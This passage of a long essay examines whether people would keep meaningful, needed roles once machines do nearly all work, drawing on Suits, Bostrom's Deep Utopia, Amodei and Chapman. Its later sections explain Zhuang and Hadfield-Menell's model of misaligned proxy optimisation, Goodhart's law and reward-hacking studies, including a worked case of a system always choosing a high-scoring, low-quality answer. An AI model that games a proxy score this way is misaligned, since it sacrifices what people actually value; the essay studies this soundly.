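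A man who plays golf while his neighbours go hungry is certainly selfish. Some critics think people who withdraw into games in this utopia would be selfish too, but there the machines have already fed the neighbours, so giving up golf would not help them.

### Mini-jobs and novels

The philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther agree with Danaher about the achievement gap but reject his solution. In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, they argue that games cannot close the gap because a trivial activity produces nothing of objective value, and people who know it is trivial cannot even sensibly try to produce something of objective value by doing it. They accept that people could flourish in other ways by playing games, but they think meaning is a separate part of a good life.

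To show this, they change the story of Sisyphus so that his stone stays at the top after rolling down a million times. He now has an obstacle and a goal he can reach, but they doubt that this makes his labour meaningful. The example is not quite fair to Danaher. Sisyphus did not choose his task, so by Suits's definition he isn't playing a game, and Hurka sees little value in repeating the same step. Someone who volunteered for the task would be playing a game, but a very bad one, and few people would count it against better games such as chess.

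Knell and Rüther expect care, teaching and therapy to remain human work. They want governments to expand these services and divide the work into "mini-jobs" so that everyone can do some. These would be real roles serving other people, but the proposal depends on machines being unable to replace human carers. Knell and Rüther assume this because they see no solid evidence that robots could ever have consciousness or empathy. Even if they are right, a patient might prefer a tireless machine to a bored neighbour doing compulsory work, so it would be better to let people choose whether to take part.

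They also think people can find meaning in understanding what others have discovered or made, for example by studying physics or listening closely to a symphony. Susan Wolf doubts that merely taking in art is enough, but they reply that real understanding takes effort. Mill found something close to this in Wordsworth. Other people don't usually rely on someone to read or listen, so this kind of understanding would not normally give people a role.

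One of their own worries suggests an exception. They fear that if everybody took up art, there would be far more works than people willing to look at them. An amateur novelist might then badly need someone to read her book carefully and give her an opinion of it, so a good reader could be more useful than another novelist.

### What a goalkeeper contributes

Games can supply much of what Gheaus and Herzog think people want from work besides money. They are best at giving people a chance to achieve excellence, since chess is harder than most jobs and a player can always find an opponent of about her own strength. Clubs and teams provide community, and their regular practices and fixtures give people a timetable. Recognition is less certain. A club player may have her friends' respect, but strangers will hardly ever have heard of her, and if people stop caring about the game, she may end up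 like Luke Lubbock after his parade.

Social contribution is the hardest for games to provide, since usually nobody outside the game depends on the result. But players often depend on one another. A goalkeeper who misses a football match may spoil it for the other 21 players. They rely on her, so she has a role, and her skill gives her a good reason to find it worth doing.

The footballers need a human goalkeeper because they want a match between people, and they would not get one if a machine stood in goal and saved every shot. She may seem to be needed only because of a rule, like a machinist who has customers because the government has banned automatic lathes. But the machinist's customers want motor shafts, and the ban gives them worse ones.

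Still, her teammates would survive without her, and a reserve could probably take her place. She cannot help to feed or cure anybody by playing well, and Hurka thinks a utopia of games would lack that kind of good. Other jobs in the sport may not need people, since a machine might referee more accurately or look after the pitch better. And some people dislike games, as Skepticus said. Wanda Hagstrohm might have enjoyed being a goalkeeper, and her team would have needed her on Saturdays, but her husband and children would still not have needed her to do anything at home.

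## Bostrom's world in which every problem is solved

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was about how advanced AI might end in disaster. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes instead that people develop superintelligent AI safely, govern it well and make good use of the enormous wealth it brings. Machines then do practically everything better than people can, and even people's own families have no practical need of them. People can also alter their own bodies, moods and desires at will. Bostrom calls this world "solved", and also "plastic", because its inhabitants can reshape almost anything, including themselves.

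Bostrom says he isn't trying to sell this world. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he explains that his book leaves aside how to control AI, prevent its misuse and treat machines that may have minds, so that he can ask what people would do next. People have always had to do things like earn a living and brush their teeth. Bostrom compares these necessities to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts together, and wonders what would happen to people's souls without them.

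Bostrom does not want to preserve hardship for its own sake. *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review by the blogger Bayesian Investor, quotes a footnote in which an advanced civilisation arrives on Earth and announces that the most important thing is to preserve the ecosystem, including its predators. The footnote might also apply to William James, who missed something savage at Chautauqua.

The writer Calum Chace finds the assumption implausible, because every problem people have solved has revealed several new ones. He may well be right, but the thought experiment can be useful even if such a world never arrives. In a review also called *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) quotes Bostrom's comparison of the thought experiment to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions to show what things are made of. If a life in the solved world still seems to lack something,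 the reason cannot be hunger, illness or injustice.

### One woman's day

Suppose Ingrid designs bridges. On her way home she chooses a lamp. Then she goes for a run, studies Italian for an hour and puts her four-year-old son to bed.

An engineer first loses her job, because nobody will pay her to design bridges once machines do it better and more cheaply. The same happens to nearly every other job, and Bostrom calls this loss of work shallow redundancy. Some people would still want more money to compete for things only one person can own, such as the longest yacht in the world, but they couldn't earn it by working. A few jobs might last because customers want a person to do them. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. Conscious machines might eventually compete for these jobs too.

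Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. He wants a culture of leisure, in which schools focus less on making children useful and more on teaching them to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation. Ingrid would have more time for her evening activities, and her son would still need her.

In deep redundancy, her effort serves no practical purpose in the evening either. Software that predicts her taste picks a lamp she likes better than any she would have found. Tiny robots keep her body fit while she sleeps, so running adds nothing to her health. She could wake up speaking Italian because an AI has edited her brain overnight.

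The brain editing would be extremely difficult because the AI would have to read the state of billions or even trillions of connections between her brain cells, work out what they encode, and add Italian without damaging the rest or changing her personality. Bostrom thinks this is a task for a mature superintelligence, and that studying will be the best method until one exists. If everyone learned this way and nobody went to school, the country's Human Development Index would be zero. The index measures education by years of schooling, so its education component would be zero, and UNDP multiplies the three components together.

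*AI and the meaning of life*, by Cuthbertson, quotes Bostrom as writing that "a superintelligent AI could build a perfect parent substitute." Parents who insisted on "DIY parenting" might then leave their children a little worse off. Arena's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes the AI nanny as having even the right flaws. Ingrid's effort at bedtime may therefore do slight harm, like that of the radiologist who overrules better software.

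Ingrid loses a reason to go running or learn Italian, but nobody relied on her to do these things, and she can carry on if she enjoys them. People did rely on her for bridges and for bringing up her son. She loses her role in bridges in shallow redundancy, but she loses her role in bringing up her son only in deep redundancy. Deep redundancy therefore threatens the unpaid roles that people without jobs might otherwise fall back on.

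### Pleasure, tea and golf

Bostrom has five answers, each adding something to the one before. The first is pleasure, which he says might be the most important thing. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander instead imagines a walk at sunrise that combines a parent's joy at the birth of a first child with Einstein's excitement on glimpsing relativity. Alexander adds that the same technology could supply feelings of meaning, so everyone in the solved world might score ten out of ten for purpose. This would satisfy a hedonist, but Ingrid's bliss would not give anyone a reason to rely on her, just as soma gave no one a reason to rely on Huxley's workers.

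Bostrom himself sees a limit to what changing one's feelings can do. Chace describes Peer, a character Bostrom borrows from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired his mind to delight in carving perfect chair legs, and he is still thrilled after making hundreds of thousands of them. He no longer feels bored, but his life is still boring. He is like a Sisyphus who loves rolling boulders, except that he chose his passion, so nobody can complain that a government shaped him to suit its plans. Anyone who still pities him must think that a good life takes more than feeling good and getting what one has chosen.

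Bostrom's next addition is richness of experience, such as seeing beauty or understanding a deep truth. With a better brain, Ingrid could follow proofs and hear symphonies as almost nobody can today. Simpler experiences may last longer. Bostrom thinks a person might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades, while her 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she had a century earlier. (That is a little over two cups a day.)

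She could also do things for their own sake, such as dancing or walking the dog. If she wanted a goal to work towards, she could set herself one and make the method part of it, as golfers do. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose, and it is very close to the utopia of games that Suits described. Artificial purpose gives people roles only when they play together, as a goalkeeper and her team do.

Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter could lift in two years' time. And if everyone had a robot body, the person with the best body would win. This would remove the suspense, but the weights would be just as hard to lift, and if Hurka is right that difficulty gives an achievement its value, she would still achieve something by lifting them. Athletes could also agree to use identical robot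 bodies, much as some sailors race identical boats.

### Giving someone a purpose

Alexander describes Bostrom's answers as responses to people with ever stricter ideas about what counts as cheating. Some people won't be satisfied with golf because they want to make a difference to someone, and nobody needs the ball to go into the hole.

Bostrom replies with an example of two people, A and B. A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes that A would do a certain thing herself, without help from a machine. This gives A a real purpose, because only she can give B what he wants. B could even adopt such a wish deliberately, as a gift to A. In Alexander's version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest.

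This restores a role of sorts, since the climber makes a difference that no machine could make for her. Alexander finds it gimmicky, and Bostrom admits that his example is "a bit hokey". The role would also be easy to undo in a plastic world, because the sad person could cheer himself up by adjusting his own brain. He would need the climber only as long as he chose not to do that.

Bostrom thinks subtler versions are common. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, gives the example of a couple who ask Ingrid to speak at their wedding. They might be disappointed if she read out something an AI had written, even if it was very good. They would want her to write the speech even if she already had plenty to do, because they want to know what she thinks of them. In the Everest example, the man would have no reason to pledge to be sad if the climber were already busy.

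Bostrom expects many more of these quieter reasons, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which can't be seen in daylight, because people today are too busy preventing pain and injustice to pay them much attention. The idea is attractive but hard to test while pain and injustice remain. It also leaves open how many of these reasons would involve other people, since Ingrid could arrange her days as a work of art without anybody depending on her.

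### Friends, parents, heirs and promises

People can keep a role that a machine performs better if the person they do it for cares who does it. Suppose a machine is better than Ingrid at every task a mother performs. It explains fractions more clearly, comforts her son more quickly and never loses its temper. Bostrom still thinks relationships are among the more likely places for people to find purpose. In his conversation with Bi, he imagines replacing a parent with a robot so similar that nobody notices. He thinks something would still be lost because the bond was with the original parent, at least for people who care about truth in their relationships.

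That argument applies only to bonds that already exist. A newborn doesn't have one yet, and he may become attached to a machine that looks after him from his first day. New parents would therefore have to choose to bring up their children themselves, knowing that the children might do slightly better otherwise. This doesn't seem monstrous, since parents today don't hand their baby over to a more patient couple, and few people think they should. But if the machine could recognise a dangerous fever that Ingrid would miss, she ought to let it do so, for the same reason that the hospital ought to put its patients first. She could still read the bedtime story, because her son wants to hear it from her.

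A few things in the solved world would still be best done by a human. Cuthbertson's example is a child's drawing for his parents. A machine could draw a better horse, but the parents want one drawn by their child, so the child still has a role.

This leaves Ingrid with less to do than she has now. Her son will grow up, and if she lives for several centuries, raising a child will take up only a small part of her life.

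Friendship is less secure. Greenberg says a friend of his would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but she doesn't feel this way about all her friends. The ones she has stopped asking have lost part of their role. They could keep the rest as long as she wanted their company, but she might come to prefer machines. Greenberg thinks that talking to an AI without feelings would lose much of its meaning. Bostrom replies that people might stop thinking about this, or that some AI companions might be conscious. He wonders whether the preference for human friends is just a habit of his generation. A friendship needs a particular person, but this wouldn't help Ingrid if all her friends stopped preferring humans, because nobody would want her to be that person.

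Traditions offer firmer protection, because some of them require human participants. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not be continuing the tradition. Still, taking part in a tradition doesn't always give someone a role. A woman who fasts alone on Yom Kippur may find it meaningful, but nobody else depends on it. A synagogue that needs ten people to say certain prayers does depend on the tenth person, whom a robot could not replace.

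Alexander worries that superintelligent people might find out whether any religion is true. If none is, they would have little reason to pray, and if one is, going to church might feel like a routine obligation. The answer would matter less to people who keep a custom mainly out of loyalty to their grandparents.

Promises work in much the same way. If Ingrid has promised her neighbour a table made with her own hands, she can't keep the promise by giving him a better one made by a machine. He can release her from it, and probably will if all he wanted was a table, but someone who has died can't release anyone from a promise. Alexander mentions a grandmother who hoped her descendants would remember her, which only they can do.

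It is hard to say whether people could fill their lives with roles like these. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* cites 18th-century aristocrats as a precedent. They were rich, did not look to work for meaning and spent much of their time at court on their relationships. But those relationships could win them land or a well-paid position, so they had practical reasons to need one another. Some also had to govern or fight. Retirees who are content with friends, family and hobbies are a more ordinary example, though most had a career first.

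### Meaning without a role

Perhaps people could have meaningful lives without anyone relying on them. Hammerton explains how Bostrom reaches this conclusion through the work of Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of meaning in life. Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom concedes that people in his world would fail this test, since machines would produce whatever people could have produced. But people could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and he asks why that isn't enough.

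Bostrom's own theory is that meaning comes from a purpose that is "encompassing" and "transcendental". Chace, who attributes the idea to Metz, explains that such a purpose absorbs much of a person's time and energy and reaches beyond her everyday life. A hermit who devotes herself to contemplating God would seem to have such a purpose. If Bostrom is right, the solved world could be full of meaningful lives even if it had very few meaningful roles. Someone who especially wants to be useful would still be disappointed, because a purpose like the hermit's would not make her useful.

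Hammerton enjoyed the book but thinks Bostrom leaves too much unfinished. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences could make up for a shortage of meaning, but he does not defend any way of weighing one against the other. Suppose the pleasure in Ingrid's life rises from six to ten while the meaning falls from eight to five. She is better off if the two count equally, but worse off if meaning counts twice as much. Bostrom also does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. The book has no ordinary conclusion, because a fictional dean cuts short the last of the lectures in which Bostrom sets out his ideas. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a reviewer who complains about reaching page 427 only to find that time has run out.

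Ginevra Davis, the reviewer for Arena, has a different complaint, that Bostrom describes recognisable humans in a world where they would soon have changed themselves into something else. They might then remove the wish to be needed. In *Brave New World* the government makes such changes to people before they are born, but Ingrid would make this one to herself, knowing what she was giving up and able to reverse it. On the desire account of wellbeing, it is hard to see what would be wrong with that. An objective list theorist could say that she had stopped minding a real loss. Many readers would probably not want to make the change themselves, but they have grown up in a world where being needed is useful.

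### Places without rescue

Alexander prefers an idea Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to set aside places where utopia does not apply. A climber who falls into a crevasse there could not call on machines to save her. Alexander suggests taking this further, with farming villages where people would go hungry if the corn crop failed.

People in such places would have real roles. A climber would rely on her partner to hold the rope, and a village would rely on its farmers. They would need one another only because they had shut the machines out, as the carpenters do in the Grasshopper's last vision, but people outside would not have to give anything up. The difficulty comes when somebody inside changes their mind, like the dying climber Alexander imagines, who shouts that she regrets her choice and wants the machines to come. Children born in the farming village are a harder case, because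 they never chose to live without medicine.

People would have to decide such questions together, so Alexander thinks politics might be another source of meaning. Even if a machine could accurately predict how everyone would vote, citizens could reasonably insist on voting anyway. One vote among billions would make little difference, so people might have more of a role in a village council than in a world parliament.

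Alexander also wishes Bostrom had written a story set in the solved world. The book includes fables about a fox and a space heater, but none about people living in utopia, and Alexander isn't sure he could write one in which outsiders would recognise the characters' lives as happy and meaningful. Bostrom similarly says in the podcast that removing childhood leukaemia seems plainly good, but that after enough improvements the resulting world no longer attracts people. He compares this to having too much plastic surgery.

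The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doesn't think this should worry us much. He thinks whether people can describe a perfect society today is very little evidence of how good a society could be. He quotes Bostrom's remark about apes deciding whether to evolve into humans. The apes might have listed plenty of bananas as an advantage, and humans do have plenty of bananas, but no ape could have listed music or mathematics. Carlsmith also points to the best moments in people's lives as evidence that life can be far better than it usually is, and he sees no reason to think human brains have reached the limit.

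He is probably right that failed descriptions prove little. Stories need trouble for a plot, so a good place to live may make a dull novel. But the best moments he appeals to are evidence about how good experience could become, and much weaker evidence about whether people would have anything useful to do. The case for deep redundancy rests on the assumption that machines can do everything better, not on a failure of imagination. A world could be unimaginably wonderful and still have nobody who relied on Ingrid.

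### Dario Amodei's last topic

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, so he has both an unusual influence on these questions and a commercial interest in them. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI might achieve if all went well. It covers physical health, mental health, poverty and government before work and meaning. By that point he has assumed that AI has greatly reduced disease, poverty and inequality and that democracy has spread, and he asks how people would find meaning if AI did everything. He says he thinks the question is important but keeps the section short because he lacks clear answers.

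He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that a task probably isn't meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He swims, plays video games and tries to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and it doesn't bother him that other people are much better. People could also spend years on very difficult projects, as they do now when they found a company or try to become film stars. He finds it harder to say how people would earn a living.

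Like most chess players, he fits his hobbies around a job, so we can learn little from them about how he would feel if he had only hobbies. Founding a company is also a slightly awkward example, because most founders hope somebody will need what they make.

Two years later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei was still hopeful about meaning but listed it among the things that could go wrong. He writes that people can find purpose in stories and projects they love, provided that society breaks the link between economic value and self-worth, and he warns that society may not handle this change well. Unemployed Germans felt better once they counted as retired, which suggests that the link can be loosened, though they had reached an age when nobody expected them to work. Amodei also imagines AI systems telling people exactly what to do and say at every moment. These people's lives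 might go well in most ways, but they would have no freedom and could take no pride in what they accomplished.

He had also become less confident about work. In 2024 he expected people to keep an advantage in physical tasks for a significant time, but in 2026 he doubted that this would help them much. He is sceptical that the need for a human touch will save many jobs. During a difficult pregnancy, his sister found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people looking after her. This is only one family's experience, and with his own product, but it is in tension with his hope that relationships will supply most of the meaning, because comforting frightened people is one of the main things that people do for those they love.

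In June 2026 Amodei followed this with *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic published a framework for dealing with job losses alongside the essay and said it was prepared to back the framework with significant funding. Money could help with the loss of wages, which Amodei had called the harder problem, but the refugees in Bangladesh did better with work than with the same amount of cash, which suggests that money may not be enough.

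### Chapman's village

David Chapman, who has written about meaning for many years, is more relaxed about this. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (Chapman, 2026), a "eucatastrophe" is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He doesn't know whether AI will bring one, but he thinks imagining it can correct some mistakes about meaning in the present.

Chapman thinks one mistake is to look for meaning elsewhere, such as in a higher world or in the future. Some people fear that if AI satisfied every desire, they would have nothing left to hope for. He thinks having nothing to hope for might even do them good, because hope distracts people from what is in front of them, and meaning is found only here and now. This view might have helped the young Mill, who had staked his happiness on reforms far in the future. It is harder to accept for someone looking forward to a friend's visit, because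 her hope is part of what makes laying the table pleasant.

Chapman also expects new meanings to replace the ones that AI removes, because people's sense of what matters changes all the time. New meanings have replaced old ones so far, but they usually included new ways of being useful. For example, someone who stopped shoeing horses could learn to mend cars.

Chapman doesn't think losing work would be a catastrophe, because he believes work is meaningful only for a minority. Susskind's figure for Britain is evidence against this, since only a minority of people there say their work contributes nothing meaningful. Chapman's claim that many people like the company at work more than the work itself is more plausible. He suggests they could have that company without the tedium by living in a greatly improved kind of village.

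Many people would probably enjoy this. But villagers have traditionally known one another well partly because they had to bring in the harvest together and sit up with one another's sick children. In Chapman's village, people could still sing together and would miss a neighbour who moved away, but they wouldn't need her help with the harvest.

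## A model of optimising an incomplete list of goods

People in Bostrom's solved world and in Chapman's village lose their useful roles because machines take over the work. A society might also lose them by working very hard at a list of goods that does not include roles. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model mathematically what happens when somebody gives a powerful optimiser an incomplete list of what they value. They compare the danger to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too. Their paper is about AI, but the optimiser could equally be a government with targets to meet.

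### The assumptions

A person cares about L attributes of the world, such as health and education, each of which has a numerical level. Resources are limited, and no attribute can fall below a certain floor. She can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives the optimiser a score that depends on only some of the attributes. This score is a proxy objective, a target that stands in for everything she values.

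value = U(all L attributes)

score = Ũ(the listed attributes only)

resource limit: C(all L attributes) ≤ 0

Raising any attribute while the others stay the same raises both U and C, so more of anything is better but uses more resources. The score rises with every listed attribute. The optimiser changes the world gradually, always staying within the resource limit, and raises the score as high as it can. Unlisted attributes neither raise nor lower the score.

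### Why resources drain from whatever is unlisted

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every unlisted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without changing the score, then use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. That would raise the score, so the process could not have settled.

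This may do the person little harm if she doesn't mind much about the unlisted attributes. The main theorem gives the condition under which she must end up arbitrarily badly off. The condition is that, for every amount u, the states of the world that are worth at least u to her and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the floors, form a compact set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without either running out of resources or ending up with less than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete score and any u, however low, the optimiser will bring value down to u or below, provided that an unlisted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete score.

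We can see why by picking any level of value, say 5. Of all the states worth at least 5, one has the highest score. The optimiser can beat that score by taking a bit more from an unlisted attribute and giving it to a listed one. The new state scores higher than every state worth at least 5, so it must be worth less than 5. The same argument works for minus 5 or minus 5,000, as long as the unlisted attribute can still be reduced.

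Diminishing returns are usually why the condition holds. As the optimiser moves resources from an unlisted attribute to health, each extra unit of health does less good and each further cut to the unlisted attribute does more harm.

### Five goods and 100 units

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide among health, justice, equality, education and needed roles. Value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the five amounts, and the government's score is the same sum without roles. Each extra unit of a good therefore adds less value than the one before, as with income in the HDI. Value also falls without limit as the amount of any good approaches zero, so on this assumption a life with almost no role is ruined, however healthy and well educated the person is.

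| Needed roles | Each listed good | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 11.98 | 14.98 |
| 1 | 24.75 | 12.84 | 12.84 |
| 0.01 | about 25 | 12.88 | 8.27 |

Equal shares are best for people, but the government can raise its score by cutting roles. The last cut raises the score by 0.04 but lowers total value by 4.57, so a minister who looked only at the score would see only improvement.

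This example meets the theorem's condition if we treat the logarithm of each amount as the attribute. Value can then fall without limit as roles shrink towards zero.

Now suppose instead that value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts. The best division is still 20 units each, which gives a total value of 22.36. If the government drops roles and puts 25 units into each of the other goods, its score rises from 17.89 to 20, but total value falls to 20. People lose about 11 percent of the value they could have had, which is bad but not catastrophic.

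Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system that recommends content to users, has the same form. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. This is equivalent to dividing 100 units among four goods, each valued at the square root of its units, so the best possible total is 20. If the designers list only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero but no further, maximising the listed pair gives a total value of 14.14. In the researchers' simulation, value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, ending below its starting point whichever two attributes they listed.

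So the verdict depends on whether a life without a role is ruined or only somewhat worse, which the model doesn't settle. The deaths among Danish workers who lost their jobs suggest that losing a role harms some people severely. Most retirees are satisfied with their lives, which suggests that many people can manage with a much smaller role, though few retirees have no role at all.

Under either assumption, the first few units matter most. If the government in the square-root example gives just one unit back to roles, total value rises from 20 to 20.90, which recovers nearly two fifths of the loss. This fits the finding that volunteers get most of the benefit from an hour or two a week, though the model assumes that both curves start steep.

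### Worse than the best, or worse than now

One of Neth's objections in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the model, is that the theorem doesn't show that people will become worse off, because the lower bounds on the goods may be too high. Suppose a poorer society has 10 units of each of the five goods and leaves the other 50 of its 100 units unused. Its total value, the sum of the logarithms, is 11.51. If roles can't fall below 1, the optimiser raises the total to 12.84, so people gain even though their roles have nearly gone. Neth says that in such cases the lower bound "rescues us". A country with many preventable deaths might reasonably accept this trade-off.

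He also objects that the theorem excludes every value function with a limit on how bad things can get. This condition is too strict, because an optimiser can do harm even when the harm has a limit, as in the square-root example.

Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. Under Minimal Balance, every best possible state keeps at least one unlisted good above its floor, so an optimiser that drives all the unlisted goods to their floors can't reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some unlisted good is above its floor now, and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than the present. The optimiser will then eventually leave people worse off than when it started.

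With square roots, Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance holds for a society that starts with 20 units of each good, because its total value of 22.36 is more than any society without roles can reach. Actual Balance fails for the poorer society, which starts with a total value of 15.81 and can reach 20 by giving up its roles.

To apply Actual Balance to roles, a worried person must already believe that even the healthiest and fairest society without them would be worse than her own, which is close to what she wants to prove. Ruxandra Teslo believes something like this, but the man waiting for his biopsy result may not. The mathematics then shows that an optimiser with an incomplete list won't stop at a sensible compromise on the way to such a society.

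### Officials who care, and lists with the wrong weights

Few real officials care only about their targets. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent guided partly by the score and partly by the real aim. They prove that this agent puts too little effort into unmeasured goods, and that the result is always worse than the best possible. Their model builds on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure.

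The result may not be much worse. Suppose that the five goods matter equally and that the government gives the score and the real aim equal weight. Roles then count half as much in its decisions as each listed good does. If the value of each good is the square root of the spending on it, the government spends 5.9 units on roles and reaches a total of 21.83, only 2 percent below the best. Wang and Huang call this kind of distortion inevitable, and in their model it is, but they do not prove that it is large.

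A government could also put everything on its list and still go wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study optimisers that pursue every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Such an optimiser always ends at a point where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some of these points may be terrible for people, and Cross and colleagues prove that for any such point there is some set of wrong trade-offs that would lead an optimiser to it. In their example, a restaurant system that optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

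Cross and colleagues show that such bad weightings exist but do not estimate how likely they are. In the logarithm example, moderate mistakes reduce total value only slightly. If the government gives roles half the weight they deserve, it spends 11.1 units on them and total value is 14.81, compared with a maximum of 14.98. If it gives them a hundredth of the proper weight, it spends only a quarter of a unit on them and total value falls to 11.48. So listing roles helps a great deal if their weight is roughly right, and much less if it is far too low.

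### Where the model does not apply

The theorems assume that cutting one attribute always frees resources for another, which is false when the same activity produces both. Suppose a unit spent on paid visits to elderly neighbours produces one unit of needed roles and some health, because the visitors notice falls and infections. A unit spent on machines produces one unit of health and no roles. An optimiser that counts only health will pay the visitors if they produce more than one unit of health per unit spent, and buy the machines if they produce less.

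Many roles survive like this today, because employing people is still the cheapest way to produce something that somebody measures. Wang and Huang note that unmeasured goods can benefit from effort spent on measured ones, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Roles can also improve the health of the people who hold them. A health ministry that took the Danish deaths seriously would have a reason to protect jobs, at least until it found a cheaper way to prevent such deaths.

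The theorems also describe the eventual outcome, and an optimiser may stop before reaching it. The society that began with 10 units of everything could first divide its 50 unused units among the listed goods, giving each of them 22.5. Total value would rise from 11.51 to 14.76, which is nearly the maximum. It would start to fall only when the government took resources from roles. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI training, where a high score goes with real quality early on but not later. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy find that, in their model, limiting a system's abilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something of value.

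To stop in time, somebody has to notice that life is getting worse. Neth thinks this is often hard, because the effects may appear slowly and have other causes. A government could avoid the problem by keeping every unlisted good at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any rise in a suitable score would then be a real improvement, but they admit that protecting a large and unknown set of things is difficult. They also consider updating the targets over time.

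Finally, the model has little bearing on cases where nothing has to be traded away. If a village choir uses nothing that the hospital needs, abolishing it would not improve anyone's health score, so the optimiser has no reason to do it. Some trades are also worth making. In one of Neth's examples, 5 units are divided between two goods, and a unit of the listed good is always worth twice as much as a unit of the unlisted one. The optimiser is then right to spend everything on the listed good.

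Ilium in *Player Piano* does not fit the story of draining resources very well either. The government there provides for everybody and still spends a good deal on giving people something to do. Edgar and Wanda lack meaningful roles, but not because the money for those roles went to hospitals.

### Three ways to meet the targets and miss the point

When a country meets its targets for health, justice, equality and education but its people still don't flourish, there are at least three possible explanations. The government may have left a good off its list, as in the model. It may have measured a listed good badly. Or the good may depend on who achieves the result.

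Goodhart's law concerns bad measurement. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in the 1970s. Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. This may encourage good work at first, but people soon start sending journals variations of the same paper.

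*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four forms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. School tests can illustrate all of them. The school with the highest marks this year was probably lucky as well as good (regressional). Extra lessons may help in ordinary schools, but not in one that drills its pupils for twelve hours a day (extremal). Children with many books at home may do well in tests, but sending books to every home may change little if the books were mainly a sign of educated parents (causal). A head teacher can raise the average by telling weak pupils to stay at home on test day (adversarial).

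A measure can be informative in ordinary use and still lead to the worst option when somebody maximises it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers from an AI model. Each answer's score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often it appears | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
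| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In a random sample of answers, better ones would tend to score higher, because C rarely appears. But a system that always chose the highest-scoring answer would give C every time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a correlation does not justify maximising a proxy, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether a proxy does depends partly on extreme cases. If extremely good results are more common than extremely large errors, the highest scores will mostly belong to things that are actually good, and choosing them remains useful.

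An employment rate is a bad measure of roles. If the government of Ilium added employment to its list, it would count the men standing around the hole as a success, and it could meet the employment target without making anybody needed. If its officials then came to care about the employment figure itself, C. Thi Nguyen would call this value capture, in which a simplified and usually numerical version of a value replaces the richer one.

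### Doing more for people cannot make them needed

Suppose Ilium's government corrects both mistakes. It puts needed roles on its list, gives them the right weight and measures them perfectly. Then it asks a very capable machine to produce more of them. The machine can build houses, cure diseases and teach children, but each time it takes over something that people used to do for one another.

An optimiser can make more food and give it to Wanda, but it can't make her needed in the same way, because being needed depends on her counterfactual contribution, the difference her help makes to other people. When a machine helps those people, it raises what they would have without her, so her contribution falls unless her help becomes more useful too.

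In a town where 100 people need nursing, if machines can look after 40 of them as well as a person could, the other 60 need human nurses. If machines can look after 90, only 10 people need human nurses, and if machines can look after all 100, nobody does. All 100 patients get good care in every case, but nurses lose their roles as fewer patients need them, even if the town keeps paying every nurse.

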